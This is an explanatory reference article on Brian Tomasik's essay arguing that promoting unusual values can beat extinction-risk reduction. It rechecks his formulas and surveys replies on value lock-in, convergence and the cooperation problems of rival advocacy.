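# Brian Tomasik's "Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk"

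## What does the essay argue, and does its calculation hold?

Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, argued that people with unusual values usually do more good, judged by those values, by winning supporters for them than by making human survival more likely. Values spreading, also called moral advocacy, means trying to change what people or their successors care about so that the far future goes better. Tomasik writes about ethics, animals and the far future, and his main concern is reducing suffering. According to the biography on his personal site, he earned a computer science degree in 2009 and worked at Microsoft on Bing's search results until 2013, when he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. The essay is dated 6 April 2013. It began as a post on Felicifia, a forum for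 utilitarians (people who judge actions by the happiness and suffering that result), and he then moved it to his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering.

Many altruists in that circle put human survival first because the future could be so large. They rely on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a post on the philosopher David Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, discusses a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If there could be 10^16 future people, reducing the risk of losing them by one in a hundred million has an expected gain of a hundred million lives.

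Some utilitarians want much more than survival. They hope for utilitronium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible per unit of resources. EA Forum's *Hedonium* gives "hedonium" as a near-synonym, though "utilitronium" can also cover other things a utilitarian might value, such as satisfied preferences. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described how a machine might make such matter by running digital minds in a state of euphoria and leaving out memory, language, perception and anything else pleasure does not need.

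Tomasik does not want utilitronium himself. He argues on behalf of "Bob", a positive-leaning utilitarian, who gives relatively more weight to creating happiness, while Tomasik gives more to reducing suffering. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay he began in 2011, he put the chance that space colonization would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70%, since colonists might spread wild animal life to other planets or run vast numbers of simulated minds that suffer. On the Felicifia thread *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, he wrote that he was "not actually out to sell the idea" of utilitronium. He claims only that anyone who did want it should promote it before working to reduce extinction risk.

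### The argument in words

Bob starts with the plausible idea that the most important thing he can do is make sure humans survive into the far future, when they will be able to colonize space, turn whole solar systems into computers and run astronomical amounts of whatever he values.

Tomasik replies that Bob commits what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called the giant cheesecake fallacy. In Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The mistake is to infer what a powerful mind will do from what it could do, without considering its motives. Future people could fill the universe with utilitronium, but most people alive today would think the result boring or pointless, and some would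 call it a dystopia. If their descendants agree, Bob can help save humanity and get almost nothing he cares about.

Tomasik also argues that one more person should achieve more by promoting utilitronium than by trying to prevent extinction. Nearly everyone already wants humanity to survive for the sake of their children, neighbours and projects, and he expects governments to spend billions on safeguards for those reasons. Extinction risk is also hard to influence because so much of it depends on economic and geopolitical forces that no small group controls. Hardly anyone is working for utilitronium, however, and he thinks the intuition behind it is "probably not too hard to spread".

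A Felicifia member posting as Arepo broadly agreed but found "values spreading" too narrow a label. Arepo wrote that extinction work should compete with anything that improves life given that humans survive, which might include kind habits that spread from person to person, such as holding a door open. Tomasik answered that utilitronium differs from door-holding because most people do not see it as good, and that he could think of no indirect approach that would promote it better per dollar than plain advocacy.

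Tomasik uses utilitronium as the worked example, and extends the reasoning to egoists who want the future to hold as many happy copies of themselves as possible, people who prize a particular kind of knowledge, such as proofs in number theory, and cheesecake lovers. Each of them values something that a civilization could produce in enormous quantity if it tried, but that few people will try to produce. Neither condition holds for a person with ordinary hopes for the future. Survival already secures most of what matters to that person, which is one reason to take the "often" in the title seriously.

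### The formulas

Tomasik supposes that N people are competing to shape the future, that U of them want utilitronium, and that humans have a probability P of colonizing space. He guesses that U/N is below 10% and that P is above 10%, maybe above 40%. On Bob's scale, a universe filled with utilitronium is worth 1 and an empty one is worth 0. An ordinary human future is worth so much less than 1 that Tomasik initially treats it as 0 too.

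If humans do colonize space, each of the N people might have an equal chance of deciding the whole outcome, or they might divide the resources equally. Bob's expected share is U/N either way. Before he does anything, then, the future is worth

P · U/N

to him. He can now push on one factor or the other. If he raises P by X percent, the product goes up by X percent, and his work is worth X · P · U/N. If he raises the number of supporters by Y percent, the product goes up by Y percent, and his work is worth Y · P · U/N. Everything except X and Y cancels when he compares the two, so the larger percentage wins.

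Tomasik then guesses that a multi-million-dollar organization working on extinction "would be lucky" to achieve X = 0.1%, while a pro-utilitronium organization of the same size might plausibly add 1%, 5% or 10% to the number of supporters. On those figures, values spreading is 10 to 100 times as good.

Tomasik also shows when values spreading loses its advantage. If 50 million of 500 million people already support utilitronium and the organization wins over 50,000 more, the number of supporters grows by only 0.1%, despite the many converts. This is the same as X, so Bob has no reason to prefer either option.

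So far ordinary futures have counted for nothing. When U/N is tiny this becomes a risky simplification, because even a slight value, spread over nearly all of the future, could outweigh the sliver that goes to utilitronium. Tomasik therefore adds E, the value of a future without utilitronium, which he guesses to be below 0.001. A colonized universe is now worth U/N from the utilitronium part plus (N−U)/N · E from the rest. With U far smaller than N, that is close to U/N + E. Extinction work protects both parts:

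X · P · (U/N + E)

Values spreading is still worth Y · P · U/N. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the ratio of extinction work to values spreading:

(X/Y) · [1 + E/(U/N)]

The bracketed term corrects for everyone else's futures. Tomasik tries U/N = 0.00001, which is 5,000 supporters among 500 million people, and E = 0.0001. The term then equals 11, so extinction work compares eleven times more favorably with values spreading than in the simple version. He says values spreading would still be far ahead, because with only 5,000 initial supporters, X/Y could easily be 1/1000 or lower.

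### Checking the arithmetic

The checks that follow are this reference's own, and they use Tomasik's figures wherever he gives them.

Tomasik's calculation does not match his definition of X. He writes that Bob reduces the risk of extinction by X%, but then multiplies X by P, the chance that things go well. X · P is the right gain if Bob makes survival X% more likely than it was. If he removes X% of the risk, the gain is X · (1−P), because the risk is 1−P. (In the model, any future in which humans never colonize space counts as the bad outcome.) The two formulas agree when P is 50%, but the second gives a gain 1.5 times as large at P = 40% and 9 times as large at P = 10%. At P = 10%, using the second formula would nearly eliminate a tenfold advantage for values spreading, but would leave a hundredfold one at about elevenfold.

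X · (1−P) assumes that Bob's work reduces every extinction risk between now and the colonization of space. If it reduces only some of them, the gain is smaller, which helps Tomasik's argument. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists focusing on cumulative risk rather than the risk in a given period among the errors that inflate the value of preventing extinction. Suppose the risk this century is 20% and the chance of surviving everything afterwards is 50%, so that P is 40%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of one percent, to 19.98%, raises P by 0.01 percentage points. Tomasik's formula gives 0.04 points, and X · (1−P) gives 0.06. His formula may therefore understate or overstate the value of extinction work, depending on which risks an extinction organization reduces.

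The example with 5,000 supporters is closer than Tomasik makes it look. He gets a wide margin by assuming X/Y is 1/1000, but his earlier guesses put it between 1/10 and 1/100. With X = 0.1% and Y = 1%, the ratio 11X/Y is 1.1, so extinction work is slightly better. The two break even at Y = 1.1%, or 55 converts. At Y = 10%, or 500 converts, values spreading is about nine times better. If X also stands for a cut in the whole risk and P is 10%, break-even rises to 495 converts, which Bob's best guess barely exceeds.

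Winning 55 converts, or even 495, is probably not demanding for an organization with millions of dollars, and in the other example Tomasik credits one with 50,000. Counting converts also shows something that the percentages hide, which is that the campaign's value doesn't depend on how many supporters Bob already has. If he can win a fixed number of converts, C, each adds 1/N to his share of the future, so the campaign is worth P · C/N, which does not depend on U. Winning 50,000 people among 500 million is therefore worth exactly as much when utilitronium has 5 million supporters as when it has 50 million. Yet Tomasik's ratio goes from even with 50 million supporters to ten to one in favour of values spreading with 5 million, because survival is worth a tenth as much to Bob when he has a tenth as many allies.

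A small U could still help Tomasik's argument in another way. He mentions "low-hanging fruit", people who would support utilitronium if anyone suggested it to them, and a neglected cause may have more of them left, which would make converts easier to win. That is an empirical claim about persuasion, which the formula does not establish. There is also a case for thinking in percentages, since a movement grows in proportion to its size if supporters recruit their friends. But a movement of 5,000 would then add few people each year, so the "really big" Y that Tomasik expects when U is small would need another explanation.

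The number of converts Bob needs depends heavily on E. The table shows how many he needs to match a 0.1% rise in the chance of survival, with N at 500 million. It includes a small correction that Tomasik leaves out: a convert turns a slice of the future worth E into one worth 1, so the gain is 1−E rather than 1. The correction is negligible when E is tiny.

| Value of an ordinary future to Bob (E) | Converts needed, starting from 5,000 supporters | Converts needed, starting from 50 million |
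|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50,000 |
| 0.0001 | 55 | about 50,000 |
| 0.001 | about 500 | about 50,500 |
| 0.01 | about 5,100 | about 55,000 |
| 0.1 | about 56,000 | about 106,000 |
| 0.5 | about 500,000 | about 550,000 |

Bob, the essay's example, thinks an ordinary future is worth less than a thousandth of the best one, so his target is low. For someone who thinks it is worth a tenth, the target is in the tens of thousands even if the cause has hardly any supporters yet. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calls a view "fussy" if it counts few futures as close in value to the best, and "easygoing" if it counts many. Tomasik's argument applies to people with fussy views, but many people with unusual values are not that fussy. They would like the future to contain more of some neglected good, but would be pleased enough with a flourishing civilization that lacked it.

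The entries in the table are also proportional to X. Tomasik presented 0.1% as a lucky result, and he may have been generous to his opponents. If the same money made survival only 0.001% likelier, every entry would be a hundred times smaller, and a Bob who valued ordinary futures at a tenth of the best would need about 560 converts. The essay gives no measurements to support its values for X or the price of a convert, and changing either by a factor of ten is enough to reverse the close cases.

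The argument assumes that a group's influence is proportional to its size. Tomasik says so openly, but the assumption is strong, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives several reasons to doubt it, including the possibility of trade. Most people might have common-sense tastes and be content with a wonderful Milky Way, while a small group of utilitarians wants as much of the universe as it can get. The majority could then keep the home galaxy and let the utilitarians have the others, giving each side nearly all it hoped for. Because a small group of utilitarians would do almost as well as a large one, Bob would have little need for converts. Survival would be worth close to 1 to him rather than U/N, so he should work on reducing extinction risk.

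Such a bargain fails if the other side also wants every galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that many more people in a very rich civilization will have such insatiable appetites, some of them purely selfish. Bob's share of this insatiable group is then what matters. As a rough guess, they suggest that altruists who make up one in a thousand of the population might make up one in a hundred of that group. If the same held for supporters of utilitronium, their influence would still rise in proportion to their numbers, but from a base ten times higher, and the break-even number of converts would fall from 55 to 10.

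Politics could have the opposite effect, and in two cases the percentage gain in supporters would be the wrong thing to measure. Under majority rule, the majority might ban goods it does not value, and then going from 5,000 supporters to 10,000 would gain Bob nothing. If a handful of people end up with the power, his converts among the public would matter little, and one convert within that handful could matter more than all the others.

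The calculation also depends on who counts as a supporter. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two people can both accept classical utilitarianism and still disagree about which experiences are best, or which physical structures produce them most efficiently, so they may want different kinds of utilitronium. If only one convert in ten wants Bob's kind, and the other nine want something he values no more than an ordinary future, then with 5,000 nominal supporters and E at 0.0001 he needs about 505 converts to break even instead of 55. U is also strictly the number of supporters in the far future. Tomasik concedes in a footnote that this number may drift back after Bob has raised it, so a convert made today counts only to the extent that the change lasts.

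## Would values spread today still shape the far future?

In his footnote about drift on the Essays on Reducing Suffering site, Tomasik is also hopeful because he thinks values are "permanently malleable in some measure". He guesses that Bob could change U/N, the far-future share of supporters, by at least a single-digit percentage in expectation. The case for values spreading depends on this guess, but he gives no evidence for it.

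Bob's work can still affect the far future even if his movement shrinks. Suppose he turns 5,000 supporters into 5,500, and over the following centuries the movement shrinks to a tenth of whatever size it had reached. The far future then has 550 supporters instead of 500, still a gain of 10%. But if the number of supporters tends to return to some fixed level, the far future will have that many with or without Bob's campaign.

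Even proportional shrinkage somewhat favors work on extinction risk, because it leaves more of the future to people with ordinary aims. With E at 0.0001, a 10% gain in supporters gives Bob a ninefold advantage if his group has 5,000 members, but almost no advantage if it has 500.

### Drift and lock-in

Tomasik considers the objection that people will discover the right values as they become more intelligent and rational, so nobody needs to promote them. He replies that survival pushes organisms towards intelligence because they all have to cope with the same real world, but he sees no similar mechanism pushing them towards the things he cares about. Tastes in fashion, art, theology and ethics have kept changing throughout history. He expects his own values to stay rare and perhaps vanish without advocacy.

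But if values change like fashions, Bob's converts may not matter in a million years either. Tomasik grants that entropy or Darwinian forces will very likely eliminate present values. He hopes instead for lock-in, which he calls goal preservation, where a civilization's values are fixed so that they last indefinitely. Within the next few centuries, people might create a singleton, a single decision-making power that controls the whole civilization, and build goal preservation into it. Goal preservation might also be possible without a singleton, because space is so vast that separate regions could each follow their own values, as long as no outside power took them over and each could keep its goals stable.

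Tomasik suggests that Bob can count a failure to lock in human values as a form of extinction, which lowers P. Since P multiplies the value of both options in his formula, their ranking stays the same. But this accounts only for whether lock-in happens, and its timing also matters. If a campaign's effect halves every 50 years, a quarter of it remains if lock-in comes after 100 years, but only about a thousandth if it comes after 500. The half-life is invented, but any steady fading makes an early lock-in more useful to Bob than a late one.

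William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that lock-in could happen within the lifetimes of people alive today. He is responding to the common view that the effects of present actions "wash out" over long periods unless they prevent extinction. He argues that values have drifted until now because people die, cannot choose the next generation's values, and cannot set up institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with intellectual abilities as broad as a human's, could remove all of these limits.

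A dominant power could, for example, train an AGI to enforce a constitution and give it control of the police and the army. The power could store copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from it. Rulers might live indefinitely as digital minds, and a religious zealot might edit his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith. Countries could also bind each other through treaties that AGIs enforce, so several sets of values might last side by side, much as in Tomasik's separate regions of space.

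MacAskill expects this century to settle about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He also doubts that human extinction would be as permanent a loss as people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. On these estimates, human extinction would leave this region empty only about a quarter of the time. If the replacements were as good as humans on average, preventing extinction would therefore be worth about 75% less than it seems. The same reduction applies to Bob if the newcomers are as likely as humans to want utilitronium.

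Michael Dickens, who writes within effective altruism, disagreed about the urgency of lock-in. He had earlier accepted the argument for values spreading and directed his whole 2014 donations budget to an animal charity, The Humane League. In *On values spreading*, Dickens (2015) reported that he had reversed his view only about a month before he began writing. He put the chance that civilization would collapse within a hundred years at perhaps 20%, and he thought extinction considerably more likely than the lock-in of values that were bad but not fatal to humanity.

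A commenter on the post questioned that comparison. If the risk of extinction this century is 20%, and human-level AI arrives in the same period, there is an 80% chance of AI under human control. The commenter put most of that 80% on AIs that favor particular values or give most of the power to particular groups, because power has been unequal throughout history and wealthy people have far more of it than others even in democracies. That makes such an outcome more than 40% likely, over twice as likely as extinction. Dickens replied that he had not thought of this outcome as particularly likely but that it seemed plausible, and that having missed it made him less sure of his reasoning about the far future.

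The exchange weakens Tomasik's argument from urgency, but it supports Bob less than it might appear to. An AI that serves a small group would preserve that group's values, so a campaign among the general public would matter only if it reached or pressured the group.

### Does advocacy leave a lasting mark?

About ten weeks after Tomasik's essay appeared, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to its thesis in *Against moral advocacy* (2013). He called it "far-fetched" that anyone could change long-term social values, but his main objection was that the change would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. In a passage that Dickens quotes, he estimated that persuading another 10% of the world to share his values would make the future less than 1% better through its effect on far-future values.

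Dickens takes this to mean that changes in present values should be discounted by an order of magnitude. In Tomasik's simplest case, this would cut the advantage of values spreading from 10–100 times to 1–10 times. In the case with 5,000 supporters, it would raise the break-even point from 55 converts to 550, slightly above the 500 in Tomasik's most hopeful guess.

Christiano's estimate, however, may reflect both his opinion of other people's values and his doubt that conversions today will make much difference later. If he thought that other people would make the future nine-tenths as good as he would, converting a tenth of the world would gain only about 1%, even if every conversion lasted forever. That reason for a discount wouldn't apply to Bob, who thinks the futures other people would make are nearly worthless. But a few months earlier, Christiano had guessed that a mixture of humanity's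 long-term interests would be worse than his own values by perhaps a factor of ten. Most of his discount therefore seems to come from doubt about the lasting effect of conversions, which does apply to Bob.

Dickens found no obvious flaw in Tomasik's mathematics, but he gave the result little weight because its inputs come from intuition. In animal advocacy, for example, charities can try to measure whether people eat less meat, though even that is difficult. People who eat less meat may plausibly care more about animals and pass that concern on, but he knew of little evidence that they do. He saw no advantage in this respect over extinction work, which also lacks good evidence.

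In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), Tobias Baumann considers the worry that values return to an equilibrium. Advocacy can provoke opposition that cancels it. He gives the example of the Westboro Baptist Church, whose campaign against gay people may have created more activists for gay rights. People in the past also promoted many positions that are now irrelevant. Baumann answers that the effects of advocacy need not fade just because values change unpredictably, and that they could grow if new activists recruit others. He points to democracy, feminism and anti-racism as large changes that advocates helped bring about.

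These examples are evidence against a strict equilibrium, but they come from movements that succeeded, so they tell us little about how attempts usually turn out. Baumann also expects little backlash against the causes he has in mind, because people who disagree with them rarely fight for the exact opposite. This is reasonable for compassion towards animals, but less so for utilitronium, since Tomasik himself says many people might see a universe full of it as a dystopia.

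Another possibility is that values change because of technology rather than advocacy. Slavery may have ended because abolitionists persuaded people, or because industrialization made slave labor obsolete. Baumann thinks values and technology probably influence each other. Concern for animals hastens the development of meat grown without slaughter, and nationalism may have sped up the invention of new forms of warfare. If he is right, a campaign can have some lasting effect through the technology it encourages, even where values depend mostly on economic conditions.

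Tomasik's most useful reply is that advocacy may have permanent effects even if the distribution of values later reverts. It creates altruists who can work on pivotal events in the coming decades and centuries, such as the development of advanced AI. Before public opinion swings back, one of them might help decide what an AGI will preserve.

On this view, values spreading can still matter even if values drift, but Bob gains a few extra workers now rather than a slightly larger share of votes or resources in the far future. How much they help depends on their skills and on whether a pivotal event happens during their careers. Some of them might decide to work on extinction risk. Baumann himself remained "fairly agnostic" about whether advocacy does more good than working directly on technology.

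### Would people reach the same values anyway?

Bob's work could last and still be unnecessary if people would have adopted his values without him. Dickens leaned towards the convergence hypothesis, which holds that people who reflect well and long enough will come to hold similar values. He cited the psychologist Steven Pinker on the decline of violence and the philosopher Peter Singer on the widening circle of compassion, and expected concern for all sentient beings to become widespread eventually. He also thought that most objections to utilitarianism come from well-understood biases, which future technology might correct, for example by letting people feel what it is like to be a chicken. The commenter answered that "one man's bias is another's intrinsic value", and noted that most members of LessWrong, a forum devoted to overcoming bias, are not utilitarians of Dickens's kind.

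Christiano had argued in "Why might the future be good?", a post from February 2013, that "what natural selection selects for is patience". He reasoned that patient investors accumulate more wealth, and that people who care about later generations may have more children or build institutions that outlive them. In his view, the people who most influence the world a thousand years from now will be those who today care what happens then. He also expected humanity's long-term values to be fairly well aligned after reflection.

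This partly answers Tomasik's complaint that nothing pushes minds towards good values. But a person can be patient in pursuit of anything, including shrines to himself, and Bob's patient converts would benefit from the same process as everyone else's. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, explored the difficulty with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

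dx/dt = x · (f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which it spreads its values, and f̄ is the average rate across the population. Crawford starts with altruists who care about the long term and make up 1% of the population. If they spread their values 50% faster than everyone else over a year, they reach 10% of the population within 5 years and 60% within 10. He then adds fanatics, who also care about the long term, start at 0.2% of the population, and spread their values 20% faster than the altruists. The altruists' share now peaks at just over 20% and then declines, while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

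Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently, but he thinks altruists are equally unlikely to. Altruists may also hesitate to act drastically because they take the risks and their own moral uncertainty seriously, while people with short-term aims can still build institutions with very long-lasting effects. All the rates in Crawford's model are assumptions, so it cannot predict who will win, but it does show that patience alone does not give altruists an advantage.

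In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue more broadly against expecting values to converge. Nearly everyone now values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any aim. As technology lets people pursue what they value for its own sake, their aims may diverge. For example, a life optimized for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which would seem poor to someone who thinks wellbeing consists in satisfying preferences.

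Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their values may diverge as they do more, just as walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

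Moorhouse and MacAskill are equally wary of extrapolating from moral progress. People with modern values will naturally think history has improved as it approached those values. Many past reforms also succeeded because the victims could protest and strike, but chickens cannot do this, and designers could make digital minds that never complain. Wise AI advisers would not guarantee agreement either, since people may ignore advice that departs too far from what they already want. Christiano's selection for patience may not have enough time to take effect if people make the major decisions soon.

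Their main argument is philosophical. If moral realism is true, some moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks, but the correct view may be so strange that people avoid learning it, or learn it and don't act on it. If there are no such facts, people have to choose how to improve their views, including how far to trust their first intuitions, how much to value simplicity, and how far to move from their present preferences. People who start with different views and make different choices have no reason to reach the same conclusions.

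This is a good argument against expecting near-universal agreement on one best future, but it is weaker against the modest convergence that Christiano had in mind. MacAskill and Christiano differ more in tone than in their estimates. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5% to 10% of what it could be, which is close to Christiano's guess that humanity's values would be worse than his own by a factor of ten.

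Values spreading does best if reflection can lead people to several different conclusions and their starting values largely determine which one they reach. If people's values instead change greatly and unpredictably, a small change at the start will hardly help them arrive at a particular narrow set of values, so a failure of convergence isn't enough for Bob to win.

### What evidence would decide the matter?

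Researchers could test part of this by spending several decades following people a campaign reached and similar people it missed. They would need to ask about moral views as well as purchases. If the gap between the two groups closed, that would support the equilibrium view, while a gap that held or widened would support Baumann. Historians could also compare places with similar technology but stronger or weaker reform movements, to help separate the abolitionists' influence from that of industrialization.

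The most informative test of whether values converge would give people with very different moral starting points the same long period of informed deliberation. Movement toward agreement would support Christiano's side, while Bob's work would look more worthwhile if people's first views still predicted their last ones. The study would cover only a small part of the reflection that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, so finding no convergence would be weak evidence against it. The date of any lock-in matters at least as much and is even harder to study in advance. A campaign whose influence fades could be worth hundreds of times more if values are fixed in one century than if they are fixed in five.

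## Is promoting one's own values uncooperative?

Even if Bob could make a lasting change to people's values, others could reason as he does. The third objection Tomasik considers is that everyone would then promote their own values and leave preventing extinction to someone else.

Tomasik replies that one person's choice influences few other people. He thinks the risk of extinction would hardly change even if every effective altruist stopped working on it. Most people would keep trying to prevent extinction for their own reasons, and since they aren't trying to maximize any single value, Bob's argument wouldn't persuade them to stop.

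Tomasik considers that others might imitate Bob. If nine of Bob's friends, each with a different pet cause, follow him out of extinction work, the loss is ten times what his departure alone would cause. Tomasik thinks people rarely have that much influence, and that values spreading may be 10 or 100 times as effective as extinction work. But if it is only 10 times as effective, the loss cancels the gain from Bob's switch.

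Someone as prominent as Nick Bostrom might draw 100 people away from work on extinction risk, though Tomasik expects that such a person could also win dozens of supporters for utilitronium. In the example with 5,000 supporters, 50 converts would make up for the loss if the 101 people who left would together have raised the chance of survival by no more than about 0.09%. Tomasik thinks a whole organization would be lucky to raise it by 0.1%, so his reply narrowly holds in this case.

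### Rival advocates

Christiano was more concerned that when one group spreads its values, groups with other values can do the same, and their efforts largely cancel out. All the groups would prefer a world in which everyone worked to increase the total benefits available instead of competing over how to divide them.

Suppose, using Tomasik's figures, that ten organizations with different values can each either make survival 0.1% more likely or increase their own following by 1%. If all ten work on survival, the future becomes about 1% more valuable to each of them. An organization that switches to recruiting while the others continue gains about 1.9%. But if all ten switch and win equal numbers of people from one another, their shares stay the same and none of them gains. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly, but if all of them do so, they all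 do worse than if they had cooperated.

Bob might avoid having his efforts cancelled out by rival campaigns if he converts people with ordinary hopes who aren't campaigning themselves. But those people still lose, because part of the future goes to something they find pointless. Having no rivals helps Bob gain more, but it doesn't make his campaign more cooperative.

Christiano had other reasons for restraint. He would often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even with no realistic hope that the other side would reciprocate. To explain why, he imagined a person facing a perfect copy of themselves, created moments earlier, and asked how long the two would have to live apart before it made sense for one to betray the other. He also pointed out that altruists depend on the rest of the world's goodwill, and that a cause most people consider good attracts more help. Finally, he was inclined to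 give other people's considered preferences some weight for their own sake. Bob may not share that inclination, but he also needs other people's goodwill.

Tomasik resisted these arguments at first. He later added a note at the top of his essay saying that he disagrees with it "insofar as it encourages defection" (making the selfish choice) in prisoner's dilemmas with many parties. He had come to find the strategic value of compromise more persuasive. He wrote that purely self-promotional values spreading wastes resources that could go to projects that benefit everyone. But he thinks people should welcome logical arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they really care about.

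The note does not retract the formulas. They could be right about what Bob gains by acting alone and still be bad guidance if everyone followed them.

### Emacs and Vi

Tomasik's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) works through a dilemma of this kind at a fair for altruists. One club promotes the text editor Emacs, another promotes its rival, Vi, and each considers the other's program harmful. An hour spent organizing the fair brings each club 10 email signups, while an hour spent on a club's own booth brings it 15 and its rival none. Each club subtracts half a point for every signup its rival gets.

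If both help to organize, each gets 20 signups and loses 10 points for the rival's 20, scoring 10. If only Emacs helps, it gets 10 signups and Vi gets 25, so Emacs scores 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 and Vi scores 25 − 5 = 20. If each works on its own booth, each gets 15 signups and scores 7.5. The table gives the score for Emacs first.

| | Vi helps | Vi promotes itself |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs helps | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
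| Emacs promotes itself | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Emacs scores 10 points more by promoting itself, whatever Vi does. It gets 20 instead of 10 if Vi helps, and 7.5 instead of −2.5 if Vi doesn't. Vi is in the same position, so both clubs promote themselves and get 7.5 each when they could have had 10. Hostility makes this worse but doesn't cause it. If the clubs counted only their own signups, each would still do better by promoting itself, and each would get 15 instead of 20.

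The result can change if the fair returns every year, because a club that promotes itself this year can expect its rival to retaliate. Suppose each club helps until the other promotes itself, and then never helps again. A club that promotes itself then gains 10 points once and loses 2.5 points at every later fair. With these scores, a club does at least as well by cooperating if there is always at least an 80% chance of another fair.

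Correlated choices could matter even in a single round. If the two clubs decide in the same way, each can expect the other to choose as it does, so the only realistic results are 10 each if both help or 7.5 each if neither does. Douglas Hofstadter called this idea superrationality. Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote the essay's section on it, doubts that most people are similar enough for it to apply. The scores support his caution, since by this reasoning Emacs should help only if its choice raises the probability that Vi helps by more than 80 percentage points.

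Oesterheld thinks there are better partners for cooperation elsewhere in the multiverse, which may contain many agents who reason about decisions as he does but have different values. If he is nice to their values, that is evidence that they will be nice to his. In a longer 2017 work, he argued that this kind of cooperation favors some values spreading, such as promoting benevolence and moral reflection, because agents with many different values would welcome the results.

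In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik recommends helping other value systems when it does them a lot of good and requires little sacrifice, and stopping if their supporters don't cooperate. He admits that cooperation is much harder among many parties than between two, and that checking whether a large organization has made a real concession can take more effort than the deal is worth.

He also applies the advice to space colonization. People who mainly want to reduce suffering should accept others' ambition to colonize space, as long as the colonizers work harder to prevent suffering there. People who want colonization should focus more on making it humane and well governed than on making it likely. This complicates Christiano's view, because survival does not benefit everyone. Tomasik thinks colonization will probably cause more suffering than it prevents, so he may see work to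 prevent extinction as one side pushing its own interests. Improving the future in ways that most sides can accept may therefore be more cooperative than either of Bob's original options.

### Bargaining instead of campaigning

Six weeks after Christiano's post, Tomasik (2013) described an alternative to open rivalry in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most wild habitats disappear. The two sides race to build the first AGI, and the winner decides the future. If each has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

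But the welfarists could offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals. They could start with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, and keep some of each kind to preserve diversity. Each side might value this deal at about 60, and would get it for certain.

The deal works because each side can give up what matters least to it, but some groups have nothing like that to give up. If one faction wants only paperclips and another only staples, and each values every extra unit equally, the first is indifferent between getting two-thirds of the universe for certain and a two-thirds chance of getting all of it. The two gain by trading only if they need different resources, or if one can make its product in a way that also benefits the other.

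Compromise also leaves Bob with a strong reason to recruit. Tomasik expects each side's share of a deal to depend on its chance of winning a fight, and he would not want a small but growing movement to settle too early. In one of his examples, welfarists with a 20% chance of winning agree to a deal worth about 34 to them and 88 to the ecologists. If they first raise their chance to 50%, the same bargaining rule gives them about 61 and the ecologists about 63. Recruiting gains the welfarists about 27 points, almost as much as the 30 it would gain them in a fight, while the ecologists lose about 25.

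Baumann is fairly comfortable with people promoting their own values. In ordinary politics, groups promote their own values and then strike a bargain in parliament, which he considers robust though not ideal. The groups could do better by agreeing to campaign less. Toby Ord suggested in 2008 that charities on opposite sides of the gun control or abortion debate could cancel part of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organization that arranged such deals. He suggested that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, and that the charities' work may not cancel out exactly.

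An approaching lock-in would make restraint even harder. Tomasik compares the race for the first AGI to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, although the rivals will deal with each other many times along the way. As the last round gets closer, a group has less to fear from retaliation and more to gain from a few extra supporters. In his original essay, Tomasik suggested that people who spread values could also build institutions that make cooperation more reliable, because helping other value systems unilaterally would not lead enough people to do the same.

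### When is advocacy cooperative?

How people persuade each other also matters. If an activist against the death penalty uses facts, logic and clear thought experiments, Tomasik argues, people who value open debate become better informed, including some who disagreed with her. If she uses deceptive images, ominous music or smears, she merely shifts power from one side to the other. He concedes that the hearer decides which methods are legitimate, and that some people don't want anyone to change their values at all. Gandhi, for example, would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, and most of us would think he was right.

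This standard lets Bob argue for utilitronium in good conscience but limits how he does so. Even an advocate who uses only valid arguments can leave out every argument for the other side. If Bob would stop funding the debate as soon as it began to lose him supporters, he is promoting his values more than he is helping people reflect.

Baumann also separates the part of advocacy that helps people reflect from the part that merely promotes a view, and thinks only the second could be uncooperative. He argues that even pure promotion is positive-sum unless two sets of values are complete opposites, and that altruistic values almost never are, since nobody wants to minimize total welfare. This goes too far, because values that aren't opposites can still compete for the same resources, as when one person wants to make paperclips and another wants to make staples from the same piece of metal. Baumann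 is more convincing about causes such as effective altruism, where gaining a new supporter takes little away from other people, especially if the supporter would otherwise have been selfish.

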